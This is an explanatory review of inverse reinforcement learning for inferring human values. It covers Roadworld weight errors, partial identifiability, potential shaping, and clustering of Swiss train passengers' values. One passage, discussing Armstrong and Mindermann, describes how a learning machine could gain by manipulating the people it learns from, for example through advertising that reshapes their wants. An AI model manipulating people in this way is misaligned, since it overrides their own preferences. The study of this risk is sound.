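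The researchers then tested whether the learned value system functions ranked 1,000 random pairs of trajectories correctly. Accuracy was between 99.2% and 99.6%, even though many of the trajectories were far from optimal. They take this as evidence that the method generalises beyond the behaviour it learned from. However, the result adds little evidence about generalisation from behaviour, because when the weights are almost exact, nearly all remaining errors come from the grounding, which had scored about as well on a similar test.

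### Roadworld: the right routes for the wrong reasons

The Roadworld drivers had three values and always took the best route for their weights. The learned policies matched theirs perfectly, with a gap in visitation counts of exactly zero in every repetition. The weights did not always match:

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Accuracy on random pairs |
|---|---|---|
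| (1, 0, 0) | (0.941, 0.004, 0.055) | 99.0% |
| (0, 1, 0) | (0.009, 0.982, 0.009) | 99.8% |
| (0, 0, 1) | (0.012, 0.011, 0.977) | 99.2% |
| (0, 0.33, 0.67) | (0.148, 0.405, 0.447) | 95.0% |
| (0, 0.67, 0.33) | (0.127, 0.695, 0.178) | 98.3% |
| (0.33, 0.67, 0) | (0.286, 0.667, 0.047) | 99.6% |
| (0.67, 0.33, 0) | (0.541, 0.318, 0.141) | 97.8% |
| (0.67, 0, 0.33) | (0.615, 0.007, 0.377) | 98.6% |
| (0.33, 0, 0.67) | (0.409, 0.017, 0.574) | 98.1% |
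| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.335, 0.351, 0.314) | 98.3% |

These are averages over ten runs, so individual runs may have been further off.

The driver with weights of (0, 0.33, 0.67) does not care about sustainability, yet the learner gives it a weight of 0.148. According to the learned weights, she would accept up to a third of a unit of extra travel time to save one unit of fuel, but she would actually accept none. The error doesn't affect her predicted routes in this network, but it makes the model wrong about 5% of random pairs and gives a false explanation of her behaviour.

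Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute such errors to a correlation between fuel use and travel time. Primary roads are both faster and more economical than residential streets, so the same segments often score well on both sustainability and efficiency, and a weight on one can compensate for a missing weight on the other. On average, the routes of the driver with no weight on sustainability score −6.798 for sustainability, −8.991 for comfort and −4.819 for efficiency, while those of a driver who weights all three values equally score −6.796, −8.993 and −4.819. Because these scores are so close, the drivers' behaviour gives almost no indication of which of them cares about fuel use.

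The correlation between fuel and time is not perfect. Driving on secondary roads uses less fuel per unit of length than driving on primary roads (9 against 12) but takes three and a half times as long. If drivers followed soft policies and the learner had exact counts, it could separate the two weights from even a small difference between fuel and time. But the Roadworld drivers never take a second-best route, so the learner cannot use route frequencies to estimate how close the alternatives are.

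In the car trip, such a driver with weights of (2/3, 1/3) always takes the ring road, but so does one whose weight on efficiency is anywhere between 0.6 and about 0.83. If a learner that also assumes perfect choices starts with a weight of 0.5 on efficiency, it predicts the motorway and raises the weight. Once the weight passes 0.6, the predicted route is correct, the gap is zero and the weight stops changing. A learner starting from 0.9 would stop just below 0.83, so the answer depends on where the search begins.

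### Exact counts and ideal agents

The algorithm is meant to learn from example trajectories, but in both environments Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues calculated the observed counts directly from the agents' true policies. This is equivalent to watching each agent for an unlimited time. They point out that in a real application the learner would have to estimate the counts from examples.

Small chance variations in behaviour can greatly change the inferred weights. Suppose the driver with weights of (2, 1) happens to take the three routes 33, 33 and 34 times in 100 trips, which is well within ordinary chance variation. The best-fitting weights are then about −0.21 for efficiency and −0.04 for sustainability, so she appears to prefer slow and wasteful routes. The algorithm's update, as printed, does not prevent negative weights. The example is difficult because her three routes are nearly equally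 good, but close decisions also reveal the most about trade-offs.

A rough calculation for Firefighters is more encouraging. Moving all the weight from proximity to professionalism raises the average professionalism score by only about 0.63. The reported spread of that average over samples of 1,000 trajectories is about 0.04. If that spread is the variation between repeated samples, a learner with 1,000 trajectories could estimate the weights with an error of around 0.05. With ten trajectories the error would be about ten times as large, too large for the weights to mean much.

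The simulated agents also satisfied the model's assumptions, since they combined the values with fixed weights and had no other motives. The firefighters chose their actions using the same soft value iteration that the learner uses to model them. The experiments therefore show that the algorithm can recover weights when its assumptions hold, but a good fit to a real person's behaviour would not show that the weights describe what that person cares about.

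Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conjecture that behaviour will be easier to collect in the real world than thousands of expert comparisons. They also warn that trajectories can be sensitive data that require privacy guarantees. A record long enough to estimate someone's priorities accurately may also reveal where they live and work.

### Related methods and human data

The group's earlier route-choice study, *Value Learning for Value-Aligned Route Choice Modeling via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Bajo and colleagues, 2025), came slightly closer to using real data. It took 100 pairs of origins and destinations from real trips but replaced the actual routes with generated ones. The researchers learned both the groundings and the value systems from observed behaviour. They report that the learned value systems were coherent with the observed choices, but those choices came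 from the simulation. The weights are not directly comparable with the 2026 results, because the earlier study divided each cost by its largest value on any road segment, while the later one divided it by the cost of the most expensive path.

Multi-objective inverse reinforcement learning infers several rewards, or the weights on them, from behaviour. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a similar setting, in which experts share a set of features, which need not represent human values, but have private preference weights. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) replaces demonstrations with preferences that may contain errors. In their 2026 paper on societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also switch to comparisons. They ask each agent which of two trajectories it prefers overall and which better serves each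 value, because behaviour alone may not reveal how the agent ranks the options it rejected.

Early work on the maximum entropy method already tested it on human behaviour. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) trained a model on more than 100,000 miles of driving by over 25 taxi drivers and used it to predict a driver's next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination of a partly completed trip. The road network in Roadworld comes from another taxi study, *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (Zhao and Liang, 2022), which used GPS records from Shanghai and predicted routes better than conventional choice models, even for destinations absent from the training data. The rewards in this study can vary with the destination and other features of the trip, so they are less restrictive than fixed weights.

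Zhao and Liang point out that maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning models how people choose routes in much the same way as the recursive logit, a model from transport research. The recursive logit treats a route as a series of choices between road links.

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes et al. (2024) ran what they believe is the largest published test of inverse reinforcement learning in a real-world setting. Their method improved route quality by 16% to 24% worldwide. Lahoud et al. (2025) dropped the assumption that a single set of costs explains everyone. In *Inverse Optimization Latent Variable Models for Learning Costs Applied to Route Problems*, they used the routes of ships and taxis to learn a distribution of cost functions, which can represent differences between agents or conditions. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) review this field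 in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* and distinguish between evidence from transport applications and methods that researchers have so far only proposed or tested elsewhere.

These studies are good evidence that inverse reinforcement learning can predict where people drive. They are much weaker evidence that it can recover people's priorities, because Roadworld shows that a model can predict every route and still get the weights wrong. Researchers can check learned weights against the true ones only when the driver is simulated. For taxi drivers, they could instead compare the learned weights with the drivers' answers to a questionnaire, or test whether the weights still predict the drivers' choices in a city where the fastest roads use the most fuel.

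## How far behaviour determines the values behind it

The Roadworld learner was given the drivers' exact policies and still got some of their weights wrong, because several sets of weights led to the same routes. A longer record of their driving would not have helped. Researchers call a quantity "partially identifiable" when even unlimited data of a given kind can only narrow down its possible values.

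### What a single choice reveals

Suppose the driver always takes her best route and the learner already knows the grounding. Let w be her weight on efficiency and 1 − w her weight on sustainability. If she picks the motorway over the city route, the motorway's weighted total must be at least as high:

−2.1w − 1.2(1 − w) ≥ −1.8w − 2.0(1 − w)

This simplifies to 0.8 ≥ 1.1w, so w is at most about 0.73. She might care only about fuel, or she might give time more than twice the weight of fuel. If she takes the motorway on a hundred more days, the bound stays at 0.73.

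A choice with a different trade-off can tighten the bound on w. When one option is t hours faster and burns f more units of fuel, w is at least f / (t + f) if she takes it and at most f / (t + f) if she refuses it. If the ring road was also open when she took the motorway, she turned down a route that was 0.2 hours faster but burned 0.3 more units, which lowers the upper bound to 0.6. If on another trip she takes a shortcut that saves 0.4 hours and burns 0.4 more units, w must be at least 0.5, so the two trips together place it between 0.5 and 0.6.

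For any number of values, choosing trajectory τ over τ′ implies:

Σ_i w_i × [A_vi(τ) − A_vi(τ′)] ≥ 0

The weights that satisfy this inequality form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. With two values, the possible weights lie on a line segment, and a choice can rule out those at one end. With three values, they fill a triangle, and a choice can rule out those on one side of a straight line.

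When a driver chooses from a finite set of routes, the possible weights fall into a finite number of regions. All the weights in a region lead to the same choices, so further observation of the driver can't distinguish between them. If the fastest route is always the most economical one too, there is only one region, and every pair of non-negative weights fits the driver's choices.

A driver who makes mistakes can reveal more about their values, as with the soft policies in the previous section, but the extra precision depends on the assumed pattern of mistakes.

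### Rewards without a known grounding

Without a grounding, the learner has to find a separate number for every state and action. In Firefighters that means thousands of numbers instead of two weights, and many more candidates fit the observed behaviour.

The extreme case is Ng and Russell's zero reward, under which every policy is optimal. It is consistent with any behaviour only if a person may choose between equally good actions however she likes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also consider a person who takes every optimal action some of the time. Under the zero reward, such a driver would sooner or later try every turning, so a single road that she never takes rules it out. They prove that under any other rule for breaking ties, a complete record of optimal behaviour can leave open which policies are optimal.

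Another ambiguity is harder to remove. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999. Choose any function Φ, the potential, that gives each state a number, and replace the reward R with:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state. After discounting, the γ × Φ(s′) from one step cancels the −Φ(s) from the next, so a trajectory's total changes only by −Φ(s_0), where s_0 is the starting state. All policies that start there gain or lose the same amount, and the best one stays best. (If the task can end, Φ has to be 0 in the final states.)

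Take the can-collecting robot with γ = 0.9, and let Φ be −10 for a high battery and 0 for a low one:

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Search, battery stays high | 3 | 4 |
| Search, battery drops to low | 3 | 13 |
| Wait with a high battery | 1 | 2 |
| Recharge | 0 | −9 |
| Wait with a low battery | 1 | 1 |
| Search with a low battery, no rescue | 3 | 3 |
| Search with a low battery, rescue | −3 | −12 |

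With either set of rewards, the best policy is to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low. But recharging is neutral under the original rewards and carries a large penalty under the shaped ones, which later searches make up for. Similarly, someone who watched a student revise every evening could not tell from that alone whether she enjoyed revising or only put up with it for the exam.

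When actions have uncertain results, rewards can also move between outcomes without affecting behaviour. A search from a high battery could earn 4 if the battery stays high and −1 if it drops, because the expected reward is still 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 3. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution. They work out what various kinds of data leave undetermined, even in unlimited amounts:

| Data | What stays undetermined |
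|---|---|
| Policy of an agent that takes every optimal action some of the time | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |
| Policy of a noisily optimal agent | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Exact total reward of every trajectory from a starting state | Potential shaping with a potential of 0 at the start, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
| Preferences between lotteries over those trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, the unit of measurement, and rewards for unreachable steps |

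So even a judge who could score whole journeys perfectly might leave some doubt about how much each stretch contributed.

The ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. For noisily optimal agents, Skalse and Abate prove that the remaining candidate reward functions rank every policy the same way in the environment where the learner observed the agent. For optimal agents, the candidates give the same best policies but can rank the others differently, except in an environment with one state and two actions.

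Suppose, however, that an engineer copies the shaped rewards into a robot with a discount factor of 0.5. This robot would search until its battery ran low and then wait forever, because recharging brings an immediate penalty of 9 and the rewards from later searches are discounted too heavily to make up for it. With the original rewards, it would still recharge.

In general, changing the discount factor from γ1 to γ2 leaves an unwanted reward of (γ1 − γ2) × Φ(s′) for entering state s′. The potential Φ can be arbitrarily large, so even a tiny change in γ can leave a large unwanted reward. With a difference of 0.01 and a potential of 1,000, the unwanted reward is 10. Skalse and Abate prove that, wherever actions make a difference, a reward learned under one discount factor can rank policies in nearly the opposite order from the true reward under another, however close the two factors are. A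 small change in the transition probabilities can have the same effect.

### What fixing the grounding adds

A fixed grounding removes most of these candidates, because the reward must be a weighted sum of the given value rewards. Requiring the weights to sum to one normally excludes the zero reward. S′-redistribution disappears if value rewards depend only on the state and action, as they do in the model of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues.

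Potential shaping remains a source of ambiguity only if the difference between two weighted sums can be written as a change in potential. Suppose a designer adds the label "progress" and scores each stretch of road by how much closer it brings the driver to her destination in a straight line. Without discounting, every complete route from her home has the same total progress score, the straight-line distance from her home to the destination, so no amount of driving could reveal how much she cares about progress.

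Even with a fixed grounding, the available routes may not distinguish some weights from others, and the grounding itself may be wrong. An equivalent grounding would do no harm, but one that omits something the driver cares about would. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, restrict the learner to a set of rewards assumed to contain the true one. If the driver takes the coast road for the view, that assumption is false, and a learner with only "efficiency" and "sustainability" will wrongly attribute her detours to preferences about time and fuel.

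### Values or irrationality

In the models so far, people act optimally, or optimally apart from random mistakes. People also procrastinate, forget and misjudge in systematic ways, so a learner might try to infer a person's irrationality along with her reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a learner cannot separate the two from behaviour alone.

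"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) models a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into a policy and contains all her rationality and biases. The paper assumes that the learner knows her whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise, so further observation would add nothing. The learner then looks for pairs (p, R) for which p(R) equals her policy.

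Any reward function R can be paired with a planner that reproduces a person's behaviour, because one possible planner ignores R and always outputs what she actually does. Her behaviour therefore places no restriction on R. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a result by Everitt and colleagues on how badly a machine can do without knowing R. Whatever policy the machine follows, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the largest shortfall possible for any policy and any reward function.

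Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and they point to three absurd pairs that are very short:

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and outputs her actual behaviour | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
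| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does exactly what she wants |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does exactly what she does not want |

The argument against simplicity starts from the fact that applying a planner to a reward takes very little code. No pair that fits her behaviour can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Each absurd pair needs only a few lines more than that description, so it is among the simplest pairs that fit.

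Third, a sensible pair has to be longer, because it must also specify her biases. For example, an irrelevant number such as the last digits of a person's social security number can change how much she will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The pair would have to specify the size of each such effect. It would also have to define what counts as a mistake, which people judge differently across cultures and sometimes from one conversation to the next.

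The third step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with qualitative evidence. The other two assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the correct pair is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity would still not single out the correct pair if it measured running time as well as length, because the absurd pairs can also run quickly.

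A related result holds without the conjecture. Suppose we reverse the sign of every reward in the correct planner-reward pair and make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour stays the same, and the program is hardly any longer. A preference for simpler programs therefore cannot distinguish a driver who wants to save fuel from one who wants to waste it but always fails.

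The problem matters in practice when a machine can influence the person it is learning from. Suppose someone buys a product after seeing manipulative advertisements. She may still be rational and now want the product, or her wants may be unchanged and the advertisements may have overridden them. Both readings fit everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine could gain by its own measure from influencing people in this way, even if it assigns the first reading a low probability, as long as the new wants are easy enough to satisfy.

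### Normative assumptions and other evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that value learning is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and these judgments often agree. Since the argument applies to people too, people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and suggest looking for a minimal set of them.

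The model of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues relies on several assumptions. Its weights cannot be negative, which excludes a driver who wants to waste fuel. It also assumes that people choose mainly by their values, which excludes a driver who wants nothing. These assumptions are plausible, but the learned weights depend on them, and driving records alone cannot confirm them.

Another reply is to look beyond behaviour. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a full house in a poker game against Bob. Only one unlikely hand would beat hers, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have estimated from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have inferred from his manner that he will. These two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

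An observer who could read Alice's decision procedure could tell the two versions apart. In one, she estimates her chances from the cards and calls if her chances are above half. In the other, she estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls if they are below half. But the observer would first have to know which processes in her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob's manner, since these processes are not labelled.

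Asking a person why she acted would be easier than inferring her values from her actions, but her answer is also behaviour. "I wanted the money" is consistent with both a planner that always lies and one that tells the truth. The learner still has to assume that people mostly report their values honestly and accurately. This seems much safer than assuming that they always act on their values, even though the order of survey questions can change people's answers.

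### When the model of behaviour is slightly wrong

Even a learner with sensible assumptions about people will get some details wrong. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes she knew it was closed will wrongly infer that she wanted a walk rather than a drink.

They also simulate a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1 unit, and the learner has to infer how much finishing is worth to her. In this model, a fully rational agent would do the work on the first day or not at all. After watching Alice relax for six days, a learner that assumes noisy optimality is very confident that finishing is worth less than 1 unit to her.

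Alice then finishes on the last possible day. The learner now attributes the whole record to noise, so its estimate returns to roughly where it started. A second learner allows for hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs and rewards. It never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring.

A model can predict behaviour accurately and still be wrong about the values behind it. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on the hundredth. A model that assumes she enjoys boring work predicts 99% of her days correctly. A model with the right goal but a few small errors elsewhere could easily score lower.

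Skalse and Abate study how inaccurate a model of behaviour can be before the reward inferred from it is badly wrong. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when the orders are opposite. If a learner assumes perfect optimality, any departure from it can make the inferred ranking wrong. A learner that assumes noisy optimality can misjudge how noisy the person is and still rank all policies correctly, but this is the only mistake that never affects the ranking.

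Other mistakes can be serious however small. In the worst case, a slightly wrong discount factor or transition probability leads to a distance of about 0.5, which Skalse and Abate consider very large. A slight change in the observed behaviour can lead to a distance close to 1, though their proof of this last result relies on rewards very close to zero, which they expect to be rare. The driver who split 100 trips almost evenly between three routes is a similar case, since tiny changes in her record could reverse the sign of her inferred weights.

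These are worst cases, and a fixed grounding rules out the enormous potentials behind some of them. Smaller errors can still change the conclusion. Suppose the driver is exactly undecided about spending an hour today on an engine repair that would save two units of fuel in ten weeks. If her discount factor is 0.9 per week, then her weight on time, w, satisfies w = (1 − w) × 2 × 0.9^10, which gives 0.41. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.95 gets 0.54 and wrongly concludes that she gives time more weight than fuel.

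More realistic models of behaviour help. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which errors in the inferred reward shrank as the model of behaviour improved. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the model of behaviour from data, but ran into significant practical difficulties.

### Ways to narrow the candidates

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of data reduces ambiguity whenever each rules out possibilities that the other does not. However, they find that most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities within a single environment. They therefore recommend using data from several environments, which Amin and colleagues (2017) and Cao and colleagues (2021) had already found to reduce ambiguity.

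The robot example shows how a second environment can help identify the rewards if they depend only on the state and action. Averaging the shaped rewards over the possible outcomes gives 5.8 for searching and 2 for waiting when the battery is high. When it is low, the averages are −9 for recharging, 1 for waiting and −3 for searching. With the usual battery, these rewards lead to the same behaviour as the original ones. If the battery is so worn that a single search always drains it, the robot still recharges under the original rewards, but under the averaged ones it stays at a low battery and waits. Watching the robot with the worn battery would rule out one of the two reward functions.

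If rewards may also depend on the next state, no number of environments is enough to identify them, because potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. Observing agents with different discount factors can then distinguish the candidate rewards. For example, a second robot with the same rewards as the first and a discount factor of 0.5 would recharge if those were the original rewards and wait if they were the shaped ones.

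More generally, suppose two noisily optimal agents have the same reward but different, known discount factors, in a deterministic environment where every state can be reached from every other in one action. Any candidate reward that fits both agents' behaviour can differ from the true reward only by a constant. This follows from the formula for potential shaping, because potentials can produce the same change to the rewards under both discount factors only if they are constant.

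This remedy is hard to apply to people. It requires two people who want exactly the same things and differ only in patience, and it requires knowing how patient each one is. Drivers who share a grounding usually have different weights, so the learner cannot combine their choices in this way.

Letting the learner choose questions to ask the driver is a more promising way to learn her weights. Her choice of the motorway over the city route implies that her weight on efficiency lies between 0 and 0.73, and watching ten more trips on her usual route would not narrow that range. The learner could instead offer her a route that saves 0.64 hours but burns 0.36 more units of fuel, which she should accept only if her weight is at least 0.36. Each question of this kind halves the range, so ten correct answers would narrow it to less than 0.001.

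The most informative questions are also the hardest to answer, because they offer two options that are almost equally good. If the learner treated every answer as certain, one mistaken answer would permanently rule out the person's true weight. Treating each answer as evidence that makes some weights more likely is safer, but it takes more questions.

Two experiments described earlier give some support to choosing data more carefully. The 2026 algorithm for societies learned the Firefighters values more accurately when it could obtain judgements of trajectories encountered during training, although it did not select them for how informative they would be. In 2025, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues avoided most of their preference queries by also asking about single features. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues still leave active learning to future work.

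## One grounding, many value systems: learning the values of a group

Learning one driver's weights precisely can take many questions, and a designer who serves a whole town can't ask everyone all of them. The designer can instead pool people's judgements about what the values mean and use one set of weights for people with similar priorities.

### The value system of a society

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues proposed this approach in 2025. They define the value system of a society as three things together:

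- a social grounding, which is a single grounding that represents what the members mean by the values;
- a set of L value systems built on that grounding, where L is at least 1 and at most the number of agents;
- an assignment β, which places each agent with one of the L value systems.

Agents who share a value system form a cluster. The researchers expect people who grow up in one society to absorb roughly the same meanings, while their priorities vary between social groups. A single grounding is also practical, because weights can be compared only if they share a grounding.

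The learner receives two sets of comparisons from each agent. In one, the agent says which of two entities better serves a particular value. In the other, the agent says which it prefers overall. Agents need not compare the same pairs. Three measures, each between 0 and 1, then describe how good a candidate solution is:

- Coherence is the share of an agent's judgements about a value that the social grounding reproduces, averaged over agents and then over values.
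- Representativeness is the share of an agent's overall preferences that its assigned value system reproduces, averaged over agents.
- Conciseness is the share of all comparisons on which two value systems disagree, taken for the two most similar value systems in the set.

Suppose four drivers compare the city route, the ring road and the motorway, and the candidate grounding consists of the usual time and fuel scores. All four agree with its efficiency ranking. Alba, Bruno and Chen also agree with its sustainability ranking, which puts the motorway first and the city route last. Dora puts the ring road last because it crosses a wetland, so she disagrees with the grounding about one of the three pairs of routes. Coherence is 1 for efficiency and (1 + 1 + 1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.917 for sustainability, for an average of 0.958.

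Now suppose the learner uses two value systems. The first gives efficiency a weight of 0.9 and ranks the city route first, then the ring road, then the motorway. The second gives it a weight of 0.5 and reverses that order.

| Driver | Overall ranking, best first | Assigned weight on efficiency | Preferences reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alba | City, ring road, motorway | 0.9 | 3 of 3 |
| Bruno | Ring road, city, motorway | 0.9 | 2 of 3 |
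| Chen | Motorway, ring road, city | 0.5 | 3 of 3 |
| Dora | Motorway, city, ring road | 0.5 | 2 of 3 |

Representativeness is (1 + 2/3 + 1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.833. The two value systems differ on every pair, so conciseness is 1. Giving Bruno his own value system, with a weight of 0.8, raises representativeness to 0.917. But his value system differs from Alba's on only one pair, so conciseness drops to 0.333. A single value system for all four drivers would reproduce at most half of their preferences.

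Adding another value system would not help Dora, because she cares only about sustainability as she understands it, and no weights on the shared scores can produce her ranking.

### Why the grounding comes first

To balance the last two measures, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues maximise conciseness / (1 − representativeness), a ratio they adapt from the Dunn index in cluster analysis. It is 6 for the drivers' two value systems and 4 for three, so two scores better. In 2026, they switched to minimising (1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness), which gives more priority to representing people well. This is 0.083 for two value systems and 0.063 for three, so three scores better. The number of groups identified in a society therefore depends partly on a formula that the researchers call heuristic.

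The full problem has two levels. The learner looks for the weights, assignment and number of value systems that give the best ratio, but it may only use groundings with the highest possible coherence. Without this restriction, it could fit people's choices better by changing what the labels mean. For example, if many drivers chose a wasteful route, it could score that route as sustainable.

A designer might think of learning the grounding first, freezing it, and then fitting the weights. A small counterexample in the 2025 paper shows how this can fail. An agent ranks three options A, C, B on one value and B, C, A on another, and prefers A to B to C overall. Two groundings reproduce both value rankings perfectly:

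| Option | First grounding | Second grounding |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| C | (0.3, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) |

With the first grounding, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give A, B and C totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which matches the agent's overall ranking. With the second, preferring A to B requires a first weight above 0.5, while preferring B to C requires a first weight below 0.5. No weight can do both, so a learner that had fixed the second grounding could not represent this agent.

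The rankings do not determine the size of the gaps, so the learner estimates it from the overall choices. This makes the model more accurate, but the choices then help determine the scale on which the learner measures each value.

### The clustering algorithm

The algorithm resembles ordinary clustering, with value systems in place of cluster centres. One neural network per value scores the entities, and each cluster has its own set of positive weights that sum to one. The learner repeats two steps:

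1. Assign each agent to the cluster whose value system reproduces most of its overall preferences.
2. Adjust the clusters' weights and the shared grounding to fit the comparisons better, using the Bradley-Terry model to turn scores into predicted preferences.

Suppose the two clusters for the four drivers start with efficiency weights of 0.7 and 0.5. Alba and Bruno fit the first cluster better, and Chen and Dora fit the second. Alba and Bruno both prefer the city route to the motorway, but a weight of 0.7 incorrectly predicts their preference, so the second step raises that weight. The learner then checks whether any driver should switch clusters.

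The second step aims to reduce errors about overall preferences, push similar value systems apart, and reduce errors about each value. The learner prioritizes the last aim by multiplying the error for each value by a penalty that grows whenever coherence falls below the best level reached so far.

Such procedures can get stuck in a mediocre solution. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore keep several candidate solutions and repeatedly pick one to improve. Before improving it, they sometimes randomly add or remove a cluster and perturb the weights.

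### Swiss train passengers

The researchers tested the algorithm on survey data from Switzerland, in which 388 people each made nine choices between two train routes. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and headway (the interval between trains). The three values were time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort.

The passengers stated only which route they preferred. The researchers constructed the value judgements using rules that counted a faster route as more time-efficient, a cheaper one as more cost-efficient, and one with both fewer changes and a shorter headway as more comfortable. The learned grounding reached a coherence of 1 in every run, which shows that the networks could learn these rules, but not that the passengers would have agreed with them.

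A single value system reproduced 80.7% of the average passenger's choices, two reproduced 81.5%, and three reproduced 84.5%. The ratio was best with two, but the researchers preferred three because the gain over a single value system was more noticeable. They had to choose the number themselves because the algorithm always used as many clusters as they allowed.

| Cluster | Weights (time, cost, comfort) | Passengers | Choices reproduced | On business | Shopping |
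|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | (0.02, 0.05, 0.92) | 262 | 86.5% | 6% | 9% |
| Time | (0.70, 0.04, 0.26) | 88 | 79.7% | 23% | 3% |
| Cost | (0.05, 0.89, 0.06) | 38 | 81.6% | 3% | 16% |
| Everyone | | 388 | 84.5% | 9% | 8% |

These are averages over ten runs. Conciseness was 0.429, so even the two most similar value systems disagreed about 43% of the choices. (The paper's text gives 46.1%, but the reported ratio of 2.77 matches the lower figure.)

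The algorithm had no information about why people were travelling, so the link between the clusters and trip purpose is some evidence that the clusters are real. Business travellers were about two and a half times as common in the time cluster as in the whole sample, and shoppers were about twice as common in the cost cluster. People in the cost cluster also had lower incomes and fewer cars. But the numbers are small, because only about six of the 38 people in the cost cluster (16%) were shoppers. Roughly 24 other shoppers were in the comfort cluster.

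The improvement from one value system to three is also modest, at about a third of a choice out of each passenger's nine. Some improvement would occur even if the clusters were meaningless, because the learner sees all nine of a passenger's choices before picking the best of the three value systems for them. The paper reports no test on held-out choices, which would have shown how much of the improvement was real.

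The large weight on comfort also needs careful interpretation. In 28% of the comparisons, one route had fewer changes and the other a shorter headway, and the learner could rank either as more comfortable. The researchers suspect that it ranked these routes to fit people's choices, since the single value system put a weight of 0.99 on comfort. The comfort network also received time and cost as inputs, so some of the learned "comfort" may be a preference for fast or cheap trains.

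Further experiments show how much the shared grounding restricts the learner:

| Method, with one value system or reward for everyone | Choices reproduced | Coherence (time, cost, comfort) |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding first, then weights | 75.0% | 1, 1, 1 |
| Both together, grounding given priority | 80.7% | 1, 1, 1 |
| Both together, penalties not allowed to grow | 89.5% | 0.64, 0.90, 0.95 |
| One reward with no values at all | 96.4% | About 0.5 or lower for each |

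Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude from the last row that people's preferences are more complex than a weighted sum of simple values, and they accept the loss of accuracy in return for an explanation. The same row also casts doubt on the clusters, because it shows that one reward can reproduce 96% of everybody's choices. Perhaps the passengers largely agreed with each other, and the model needed three value systems only because weighted sums are restrictive. Alternatively, the networks may have memorised many of the answers, since they had around 2,700 adjustable numbers for 3,492 choices. A test on new choices would help to decide between these explanations.

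### Groups that act over time

In 2026, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues extended the method to Markov decision processes. The entities are now trajectories, the social grounding is a vector of value rewards, and the learner also needs a policy for each cluster.

Learning everything from a fixed set of comparisons is risky here. A policy that maximises the learned reward may reach situations that hardly appear in the data, where the reward can be badly wrong. The new algorithm therefore starts from a fixed dataset and keeps asking questions while it trains:

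1. Act in the environment with the current policy for a randomly chosen cluster, and store what happens.
2. At regular intervals, show some of the agents pairs of stored trajectories. Ask each one which trajectory better serves each value and which it prefers overall.
3. Use the answers to update the clusters, their weights and the value rewards.
4. Improve the policies under the new rewards, and continue from step 1.

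One network represents all the policies. It takes a set of weights as input, so it can produce the behaviour that suits any cluster.

The researchers tested this with simulated agents in two environments. The Firefighters environment had 15 agents with five value systems. The simulated car environment, where the values are achievement, comfort and safety, had 28 agents with 14 value systems. The researchers compared the method with the earlier clustering algorithm, which learns only from fixed data, and with a 2024 method by Mu, Luan and Jia, which also uses queries during training. The 2024 method does not look for clusters, so the researchers grouped its agents afterwards.

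| Environment and method | Representativeness | Clusters found | Maximum utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters, new method | 0.968 | 4 or 5 | 0.17 |
| Firefighters, Mu, Luan and Jia | 0.922 | 2 to 4 | 1.24 |
| Firefighters, fixed data | 0.915 | 2 | 46.65 |
| Car, new method | 0.908 | 4 to 6 | 1.52 |
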